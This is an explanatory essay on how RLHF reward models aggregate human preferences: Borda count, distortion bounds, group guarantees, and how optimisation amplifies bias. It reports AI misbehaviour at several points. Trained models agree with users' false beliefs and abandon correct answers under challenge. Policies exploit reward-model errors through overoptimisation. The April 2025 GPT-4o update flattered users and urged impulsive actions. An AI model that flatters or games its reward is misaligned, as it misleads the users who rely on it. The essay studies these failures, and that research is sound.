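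Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure error differently. Two sets of tiny rewards can be numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour, so Skalse and Abate count rewards as close only if they rank policies in nearly the same way. By this measure, no continuous model of behaviour guarantees a good result under even the smallest errors. Any error about how much people discount the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can yield a reward almost unrelated to the true one.

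These findings are compatible. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the system had to infer a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and a slightly wrong model of the player could shift that number only slightly. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including pairs that produce identical behaviour under one discount rate and very different behaviour under another. They accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is not ruled out. A neural reward model rules out very little, so their pessimistic result is more relevant to language models, though it describes the worst case.

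Under the logistic formula, small errors in the model of choice can do harm when a comparison is nearly tied or nearly unanimous. If the model is off by one percentage point, a 75% majority still gives the same winner and nearly the same gap between the two options' scores, but a true split of 50.5% to 49.5% can reverse. Near certainty, the winner stays the same but the estimated gap can change substantially, because a choice rate of 99% implies a gap of 4.6 and a rate of 99.9% implies 6.9.

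### When a ranking is enough

Some uses of a reward model require only that it rank answers in the right order. Best-of-N, for example, returns the same output whether the model scores three answers 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 10. A misjudged κ or the wrong curve does no harm as long as the best answer still gets the highest score. This is a fair defence of using Bradley–Terry to pick the best answer, even if it is a poor description of how people choose. The defence does not cover cycles or uneven reliability, which can make the order itself wrong.

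The defence also fails when the size of the gaps between scores affects training, as it does in RLHF. If the base policy produces the three answers equally often and η = 1, the top answer gets 67% of the probability when the scores are 0, 1 and 2, but more than 99.9% when they are 0, 1 and 10.

The same weakness appears when outcomes are uncertain. Knox and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble that loses 10 points half the time and otherwise wins some amount. If the win is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 points on average and the agent should take it. If the win is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should refuse. An annotator who compares outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so even a perfect ranking doesn't determine whether the agent should gamble.

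In principle, annotators' occasional mistakes supply the missing information, because mistakes are rarer when the gap is larger. Under Bradley–Terry with κ = 1, someone would choose the safe option over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,000. No developer collects enough labels on one pair to tell these rates apart, and a few careless clicks would hide the difference. Annotators who judged the decision instead of the result would show directly that the gamble was worth taking, because they would prefer it even in clips where it lost, but they would first have to work out its worth for themselves.

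## Whose preferences are counted, and how they are averaged

Two careful annotators who see the same evidence can choose different answers because they want different things. A reward model still gives each answer a single score, which depends on who the annotators were and how training combines their choices.

### Who annotates

Annotator pools are often small; about 40 contractors ranked the answers for InstructGPT. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare three public datasets: Community Alignment, which they collected at Meta, PRISM, and the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues and Revel and colleagues used.

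| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Annotators for the Anthropic dataset made nearly 1,500 comparisons each on average, and the data do not show who made which. Only one annotator handled each prompt in that dataset and in PRISM, so a developer cannot see directly where people disagree about the same answers.

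### How preferences vary between people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Most held six conversations with chatbots on topics they chose, and in each one used a slider to rate up to four opening answers from different models. The British and American samples, 300 people each, had quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. The whole sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English. Even so, *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised training, describes PRISM as one of the best datasets for research on that subject.

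Participants largely agreed that an AI system should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed on how important it is for the system to reflect their values, which they rated at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

Participants' rankings of the 21 models also varied by region. One model fell four places among Americans, another fell seven in Asia, and a third rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement is probably chance, because random samples of 100 people also disagreed about the top ten. Differences in the topics people discussed don't fully explain the variation either. Kirk and colleagues found that ratings still differed within clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists.

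The researchers then simulated what happens when one group chooses the model for everyone. They drew 100 people from a group, took the model those people rated highest, and measured how well it suited others. In the US sample, models chosen by 100 men suited the population less well than models chosen by a representative 100. Models chosen by 100 white people suited the population at least as well on average as those chosen by the representative 100, but left non-white participants worse off.

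No model satisfied a majority of Americans. When the most popular model appeared beside three others, people picked it at most 45% of the time. Random picking would give 25%, so the model had a clear lead, but the result also suggests that people disagreed.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues worked with the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. For most requests, two of the answers expressed opposite ends of a scale of values, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary output of a Llama model. The two main scales come from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. Both correlate with common political divides, so the survey also provides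 indirect evidence about politics.

In all five countries, people's choices spread across every combination of these values. The English answers of 21 language models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, which covered only 41% of people. The 41% excludes every time someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, so it may understate how many people are content with what models write.

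Such uniform answers also keep disagreement out of the labels, so a varied pool of annotators is of limited use unless the answers vary too. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but comparing two secular answers won't reveal this. When models generated four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained a traditional answer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues then had an AI judge label PRISM's original answers by one value at a time, and fine-tuned models on the results. According to the same judge, these models beat the untuned ones barely more often than chance. When the labeled answers were instead four deliberately different ones written by one model for each prompt, the win rate rose to about 70% to 90%.

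In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. On average, the models matched human preferences 4% less accurately for the African American Language texts, and they often gave those texts lower scores. The researchers suggest that unrepresentative sampling of annotators can introduce such biases. But their experiments varied the dialect and not the annotators, so they do not show how much a different annotator pool would reduce the gap.

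### How fitting a reward model counts votes

Who made a comparison is one example of hidden context, which is anything that influenced the choice but that the reward model does not receive. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when hidden context affects the labels, fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by a voting rule called Borda count:

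Borda count of A = average of P(A preferred to B) over all options B

P is the share of comparisons that A wins across all annotators, and a comparison of A with itself counts as half a win. The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair is equally common, and that the reward model can give each option any score.

Training raises an option's score if the option wins more often than the score predicts, and lowers it if the option wins less often. The scores stop changing when each option's predicted win rate, averaged across its opponents, matches its actual average. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the options end up ranked by their actual average win rates.

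Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. The company trains it on feedback from its customers, who mostly have high incomes and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The following utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, fit the story:

| | Share of users | Other content | Grant information |
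|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income students | 80% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lower-income students | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Grant information has the higher average utility, but it loses 80% of comparisons if everyone picks what is better for them. The reward model therefore scores the other content higher by ln 4, about 1.39. Each higher-income student gains 0.1 from the other content and each lower-income student loses 1, but each preference counts as one vote regardless of how much the student gains or loses.

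A better method of fitting the comparisons could not solve this problem in general. If the lower-income students valued the two options at 0.4 and 0.5 instead, the votes would still split 80 to 20, but the other content would have the higher average, 0.56 against 0.50. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank options by average utility from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has.

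Their proof assumes that people never make mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, occasional mistakes give the votes some information about how much people care. In the Pell Grant example, the result then depends on the choice sharpness κ:

| κ | Votes for other content | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | Grant information |
| 4.6 | 49.2% | Grant information |
| 10 | 58.5% | Other content |
| No mistakes | 80% | Other content |

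Higher-income students waver because the two options are worth nearly the same to them, while lower-income students almost always choose the grants. More reliable annotators therefore make the outcome worse here, and the winner changes when κ is about 5. Inconsistent choices help only if people's mistakes depend on the stakes, and haste or a preference for long answers would weaken that link.

Borda count ranks options by average utility in some populations. It does so whenever individual tastes vary around the average independently and in the same way for every option. This condition fails when one group strongly needs a particular option, as the lower-income students do.

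### Compromise and tactical voting

With only two options, Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, but with three it may not. Suppose 60% of people rank the replies to a bereaved user as secular, balanced, religious, and the other 40% rank them balanced, religious, secular.

| Reply | Against secular | Against balanced | Against religious | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
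| Secular | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Religious | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The secular reply beats each of the others, but the reward model scores the balanced reply highest. Many people would call that a fair compromise, because nobody ranks the balanced reply last.

However, Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, drawing on voting theory, that Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Annotators who want the secular reply to win can choose the religious reply over the balanced one, even though they like the religious reply least, because this lowers the balanced reply's average. If slightly more than a third of the secular camp does this, that average falls below 60% and the secular reply comes first.

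An hourly contractor has little reason to vote tactically and would have to guess which other answers are being compared. Organised users of a product might have a stronger motive. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the incentive exists but don't report anyone acting on it.

Hidden context can also come from the developer's instructions. In Anthropic's dataset, annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

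| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A reward model trained on the combined data still scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. It had learned a single ranking from annotators' answers to two different questions, with no record of which question each annotator was answering.

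### When each pair has only one label

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that if exactly one annotator labels each pair, reward modelling gives the highest score to any answer that beats every other. They argue that this helps to explain why RLHF works well in practice, where a second label for each pair would double the cost.

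The two theorems are compatible because they start from different data:

| | Siththaranjan and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per pair | Unlimited, from the whole population | One |
| Win rate of A over B | Any share from 0% to 100% | 0% or 100% |
| Meaning of "A beats B" | Most people prefer A | The one annotator who compared them chose A |

With one label per pair, an answer that beats every other has an average win rate of 100%, so Borda count also puts it first. But that answer need not be the one most people prefer. Suppose three people, drawn at random from the population in the bereavement example, each label one pair. The balanced reply wins both its comparisons, and so comes first, 40% of the time. The secular reply would beat either rival in a full vote, but it comes first only 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, each reply wins once and all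 three tie.

If a single contractor ranks all the answers to a prompt, as at OpenAI, fitting a separate score to each answer recovers that contractor's ranking. In practice, a reward model also pools what it learns across similar prompts, so it again averages over different people. The theorem therefore shows that reward modelling can reproduce its labels faithfully, but not that it finds what most people want. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental".

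One proposal for pairs with several labels is to take a majority vote first and fit the reward model to the winners. This would rank the secular reply first. It would not help the lower-income students, because their 20% of the vote would be discarded.

### The worst-case cost of averaging

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose when users disagree:

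distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy, in the worst possible population

A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had. In the Pell Grant example, a policy that never mentions the grants has a ratio of 0.60/0.48 = 1.25. Gölz and colleagues assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same κ (their β), and that the number of users is unlimited.

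Some loss is unavoidable. For example, when κ = 4.6, a person picks an option worth 0 over an option worth 1 about 1% of the time. Suppose 18.7% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every pair of answers then splits 50–50, so the comparisons can't be used to identify the special answer. Its average utility is 0.187, while that of each other answer is 0.081. When there are many answers, a method that has to guess will almost always choose one of the worse answers.

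By making the majority's utilities smaller still and adjusting the size of the minority, Gölz and colleagues obtain a floor:

floor = (κ/2) × (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ)

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below a floor of about 1.1 at κ = 1, 2.3 at κ = 4.6 and 5 at κ = 10. If users supply several, a method might learn something from the pattern of each person's choices. The floor then holds for any method that, when one answer loses to every other, picks that answer with probability no greater than one divided by the number of answers.

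One method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), reaches the floor. It sets up a game between two policies instead of scoring each answer. Each policy produces an answer, and its payoff is its probability of winning the comparison minus its probability of losing. Both policies must stay within a set KL divergence of the base policy. NLHF looks for the Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least as often as it loses against every permitted rival. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A by equal margins, the equilibrium without a KL limit is to produce each answer a third of the time.

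| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, under the conditions above | At least the floor, about κ/2 for large κ | At least the floor |
| NLHF | Exactly the floor | Exactly the floor |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about κ for large κ, at most the floor squared | Can grow exponentially with κ, or without limit for some ways of pairing answers |

The proof for NLHF relies on the equilibrium policy at least tying in a pairwise vote with the policy that has the highest average utility, which limits how much lower its own average utility can be. A gap can remain because the logistic curve is steep for small differences in utility and flatter for large ones, so votes understate strong preferences. The floor is the curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope up to the largest possible difference. The upper bound for RLHF contains this factor squared, because Borda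 count compares answers through their records against all the others instead of directly. At κ = 4.6, that bound is about 5.5.

The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the policy can give. Here is a population with κ = 4.6:

| Answer | Utility for 96% of users | Utility for 4% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 |
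| B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |

The base policy almost never produces C, and the KL limit prevents training from changing that, so the choice is between A and B. A is five times better on average. But suppose C appears in the comparison data 150 times as often as A or B. Nearly all comparisons that include A or B are then against C, and B wins a slightly larger share of these than A does (4.9% against 4.6%) because a few users love it. RLHF therefore scores B above A. At κ = 10, the same construction can make A 500 times better than B, though C then has to appear more than 20,000 times as often as either.

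Developers often collect comparisons between answers from the model they are training, which makes such an extreme mismatch less likely. When the compared answers come from the base policy itself, RLHF's distortion can still reach about κ for large κ, but Gölz and colleagues leave open whether it can grow exponentially. All these bounds describe the worst possible population, so they are useful for comparing the methods' guarantees, not for estimating what users lose today.

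NLHF has a better guarantee than RLHF, but it does not recover information missing from the votes. In the Pell Grant example, if nobody makes mistakes, NLHF with no KL limit always leaves out the grants, as the majority wants.

### Guarantees for groups

An average over all users can meet the guarantee while one group does far worse. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) address this with a policy that can tailor its answers to a user's groups. They prove that, with enough comparisons, the policy guarantees the floor for every group at once, even when groups overlap and each user supplies only one comparison. A chatbot that knew students' incomes could give each Pell Grant group the option it prefers and reach an average utility of 0.68, higher than if everyone received the same option.

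The developer has to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. If the groups are not defined by income, lower-income students have no guarantee of their own. The number of comparisons required also grows as the smallest group shrinks.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, which they used both to simulate comparisons and to measure the utility of the result. In a second test, a language model playing 16 personas rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table gives the average distortion for whichever group fared worst:

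| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that depends on groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal mix of all options, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, serving all four coffees equally often was better for the worst-off group than NLHF, which raised utility for the population but lowered it for several groups. In the sky test, NLHF was better for the worst-off group, partly because the equal mix gave two factually wrong answers a third of the time.

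The coffee ratings show that averaging can harm groups of real people, though these people disagree only about drinks and the comparisons are simulated. The sky test concerns AI answers but involves no human judges. Brodkey and colleagues also chose some of the groups for having preferences that differed from the average, so a policy that can tell groups apart has more room to improve.

### Is average utility the right standard?

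Averaging different people's utilities requires a common scale. In the Pell Grant example, the case for including grant information depends on the assumption that a lower-income student's loss is ten times a higher-income student's gain. If the gain were more than two and a half times as large as assumed, leaving out the grants would have the higher average utility. Comparisons cannot show which size is correct. Direct ratings give more information about how strongly each person feels, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

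An average can also give too much weight to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Suppose 5% of users value an answer that vilifies a minority at 1 and a neutral answer at 0, while the other 95% prefer the neutral answer by only 0.04. The first group adds 0.05 to the vilifying answer's average advantage and the second subtracts 0.038, so average utility favours the vilifying answer. A vote would reject it by 95 to 5. Voting ignores the strength of preferences, which fails the lower-income students but protects people here, and no rule based only on the numbers can distinguish the two cases.

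Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient". This is reasonable when the utilities measure real benefits, but the vilifying answer shows that even "necessary" is questionable when they measure whatever people want. Kirk and colleagues similarly point out that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests, for example when they lack information, or with the interests of others.

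Xiao and colleagues suggest matching the distribution of preferences instead. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, the system should give the answers in those proportions. This suits requests such as a poem, where variety does no harm. In the Pell Grant example, the system would show the grants to a random fifth of students, most of whom do not need them, and average utility would be about 0.50 instead of 0.60.

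None of these rules suits questions that have a correct answer. Kirk and colleagues contrast asking for the capital of France with asking whether abortion is wrong. Annotators may disagree about both, but if they disagree about the capital, some of them are mistaken. Even a pool that matched the census perfectly would pass its common misconceptions on to the reward model.

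## How optimisation amplifies a small bias

Developers train a policy to score highly, not to reproduce the annotators' choices in the same proportions. If 60% of annotators prefer answers that agree with the user, the trained system may agree far more than 60% of the time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens for agreement with false beliefs. For example, a user might ask whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and add that they think it does. The system can confirm the mistake or correct it.

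### Which traits grow

Under RLHF, the best policy weights each of the base policy's answers by e^(ηr). Let g be 1 if an answer has some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

share with the trait after training − share before = Cov(g, e^(ηr)) / Z

The covariance is over the base policy's answers to one prompt, and Z is their average weight. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when the answers that have it have a higher average weight than those that don't. The same formula covers accuracy, length and flattery, because it doesn't depend on why an answer gets a high reward.

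Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief 40% of the time. Annotators favour agreement 60 to 40, whichever agreeing and correcting answers they compare, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^η:

odds of agreement = (0.4 / 0.6) × 1.5^η

| η | Odds multiplied by | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
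| 2 | 2.25 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 84% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 97% |

Every row uses the same labels and reward model, and only the optimisation pressure, η, changes. Above η = 2, the policy agrees more often than the annotators preferred it to.

The increase also depends on the base policy. If it agreed 1% of the time, the same training at η = 5 would raise agreement to only 7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, is largely protected from this effect.

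### Why the size of the gap can stop mattering

Best-of-N can amplify a bias even faster. Suppose every agreeing answer scores higher than every correcting one. The system then returns a correction only if all N draws are corrections:

agreement = 1 − 0.6^N

Agreement rises from 40% to 64% at N = 2, 87% at N = 4 and 98% at N = 8. The reward gap does not appear in the formula, so annotators who favoured agreement by only 51 to 49 would produce the same 87% at N = 4. RLHF would reach 87% at η = 5.7 with the 60–40 preference and at about η = 58 with the 51–49 one.

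Shapira and colleagues prove a general version, in which U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer:

share with the trait under best-of-N − share before = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Only an answer's rank enters this formula.

However, the gap does affect the ranking when scores vary within each group. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, a gap of 0.41 leaves many corrections scoring above many agreeing answers, and best-of-4 raises agreement only from 40% to 50%. The same spread would not change the RLHF table, because it increases both groups' average weights by the same factor.

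### Predicting the drift from the labels

Real annotators do not favour agreement by the same margin in every pair. Shapira and colleagues summarise their bias by drawing one agreeing and one correcting answer from the base policy, and averaging the log-odds over all such pairs:

B = average of ln [P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred)]

In the example, B is ln 1.5. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators exactly, B equals the difference between the two groups' average rewards. Under weak optimisation, agreement then rises if B is positive and falls if B is negative.

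The share of comparisons that agreement wins is not enough to predict this. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but

B = 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln(1/99) ≈ −0.09

Very weak training lowers agreement because it mainly removes the crude answers. Under more pressure, the remaining agreeing answers become common enough to more than offset this loss. Agreement rises back above its original 40% when η is about 0.1 and reaches 47% at η = 1. The sign of B can therefore wrongly predict whether agreement will increase or decrease, even at ordinary levels of pressure.

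Shapira and colleagues also allow for annotators who do not fit the Bradley–Terry model:

difference in average reward ≥ B − ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

Here ε is the average error in the model's predicted choice probabilities for these pairs, and all real and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1, an average error of two percentage points subtracts 0.22 from B, so a B of 0.41 would still guarantee a reward for agreement. An error of four points subtracts 0.44, which removes the guarantee. In one constructed case with four possible answers, B is 0.32 but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07.

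### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure this tilt, Shapira and colleagues took questions from tests of factual knowledge and added pressure from a user. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user asked whether the assistant was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

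On most prompts, the reward models scored the corrective answers higher on average, but on roughly 30% to 40% they scored the agreeing answers higher. That share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers next sorted the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N increased, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward tilted towards it and fell on the others. Some relationship was almost inevitable because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. But the result shows that a tilt measured on answers written on instruction can predict which of another model's ordinary answers will be selected.

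The measured tilt may partly reflect style. For the agreeing answers, the model was instructed not to admit that the user could be wrong, so these answers may have sounded more confident or encouraging. The researchers did not control for length or the strength of positive sentiment. Some prompts also had no factual answer, such as one in which the user asked for the assistant's favourite colour and suggested blue.

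The theorems about RLHF are also idealised. They assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, and training that finds the exact best policy. The best-of-N formula needs none of these assumptions, because it describes the effect of picking the highest-scoring answer, whatever the scores are.

### When more pressure reduces a bad trait

Training reduces sycophancy if corrections carry more weight than agreeing answers. Stronger optimisation can also reverse an early increase in sycophancy, because e^(ηr) gives a growing advantage to the highest scores. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are exceptionally clear, score 3. The average score is then 1 for agreeing answers and 0.15 for corrections. From a base rate of 40%, agreement rises to 48% at η = 1 but falls to 19% at η = 2, where the exceptionally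 clear corrections make up most answers. Agreement can instead fall and then rise if a few agreeing answers are exceptionally persuasive.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the open 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3. They asked it factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged its answers. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. In about half of its DPO pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected answer from a small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a switching rate of 35%, but swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%.

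The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer when challenged, an increase nobody would have predicted by reading the labels. An AI judge found that 5.9% of the winning answers and 6.4% of the losing ones agreed with a view in the user's prompt. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer won 10.6% of the time.

Pukdee and colleagues' result about winners and losers from separate sources helps explain this. Training rewards whatever the large model is more likely to write than the small one. That includes giving in when challenged, even if no pair in the data shows this behaviour. Across 15 further pairings of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

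Deleting suspicious pairs would not easily remove the cause. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs with little effect, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports only a slight reduction after removing 30,000. These experiments show that B, calculated from agreement visible in the pairs, can miss a trait that the reward favours elsewhere. They do not measure annotator bias, because the pairs contain no human choices.

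### Sycophancy that comes from earlier training

Preference training is only one source of sycophancy, and it may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged. In a test based on requests for advice and accounts of personal conflicts, most of the increase came earlier, from training on written demonstrations, which raised the three models' scores from 41–53% to 75–84%.

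These findings are consistent with the covariance result, which allows training to push a trait in either direction, but they are a reason not to assume that preference training explains most of a model's sycophancy. Yang and colleagues point out, however, that much of the demonstration data was written by larger models that had been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from human comparisons. The findings also come from three small models.

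The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. Yang and colleagues found that DPO increased how often OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers by 3.3 points, from 60.5% to 63.8%, whereas Blank and colleagues found a rise of 20 points. Yang and colleagues asked mathematical and medical questions and raised increasingly forceful objections, some with citations, so the model often gave in even before DPO. Results also differ for earlier stages of training. Yang and colleagues found high rates in models that had only learned to predict text, but *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which such models rarely gave up a correct answer after a bare challenge.

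### Over-optimising an imperfect reward

So far the reward model has reproduced the annotators' preferences exactly. Real reward models also make their own errors, and strong optimisation finds answers that score higher because of them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one to which it gave the higher score. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels, optimised policies against them, and used the gold model to score the results. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

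best-of-N: gain = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × ln d)

The constant a reflects how much the policy improves at first, and b how quickly errors take over. Under best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

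This decline did not require any annotator bias, because the labels followed the gold model perfectly. Choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers that the reward model overrates. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better. Under these conditions, choosing higher-scoring answers improves quality more slowly than it raises the score, but does not make quality fall. Quality falls only if errors are larger among the highest-scoring answers, for example because the reward model badly overrates a rare kind of answer.

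Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. The penalty for moving away from the base policy made the policy stop closer to it, but did not produce a better policy at the same distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far more data helps. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they prove that under their simplified model the achievable gain grows roughly as

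√(the smaller of ln M and K)

Developers should therefore loosen the limit only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range the researchers tested, raises √(ln M) by only about 40%. The formula fitted the best gold scores well, even when the researchers randomly flipped a third of the labels. A formula using ln M without the square root fitted almost as well in several tests, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact curve.

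Aouad and colleagues also used a gold reward model instead of people, and neither experiment included annotators with a systematic bias. Such a bias would be harder to detect than the reward model's own errors. If a policy exploits an error that people don't share, new annotators will dislike its answers and the developer can see the decline. But if new annotators share the preference for flattery that a policy exploits, their approval will keep rising.

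### Loss of variety

Optimisation can also turn a harmless preference into a fixed habit. Suppose the base policy uses two synonyms equally often and a share v of people choose the first one. Under RLHF or DPO, the trained policy uses it with probability

v^η / [v^η + (1 − v)^η]

At η = 1, the policy reproduces the vote, so if 55% of people choose the first of two synonyms, the policy uses that word 55% of the time. This rises to 73% at η = 5 and 98% at η = 20. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) uses synonyms to show how training removes variation that nobody wanted to remove. The same formula applies where people disagree about values: at η = 5, a view held by 60% of people appears in 88% of the answers.

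Unlike the bias towards familiar wording in *Verbalized Sampling*, this can happen without any error in the labels. The formula keeps both words equally common when v is 50%, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training to maximise average reward tends to make a policy settle on a few answers even when others are equally good. The usual countermeasures include a strong penalty for leaving the base policy and stopping training early, but both also limit how much the policy can improve.

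*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) summarises studies in which models trained by reinforcement learning on preferences produced text with less varied vocabulary, grammar and ideas than models trained only on demonstrations. The effect can spread to people's writing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study in which essays people wrote with InstructGPT were less varied.

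*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that ordinary quality checks miss this loss because they score one answer at a time. A wedding speech can be excellent by itself, and the problem appears only when hundreds of people receive nearly the same one. To find it, a developer has to generate many answers to the same prompt and compare them.

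## What happens in systems that interact with people

Users who rate their own conversations have more reason than paid annotators to reward agreement. When a company trains a system on those ratings, the system can also influence the people whose ratings help train its next version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

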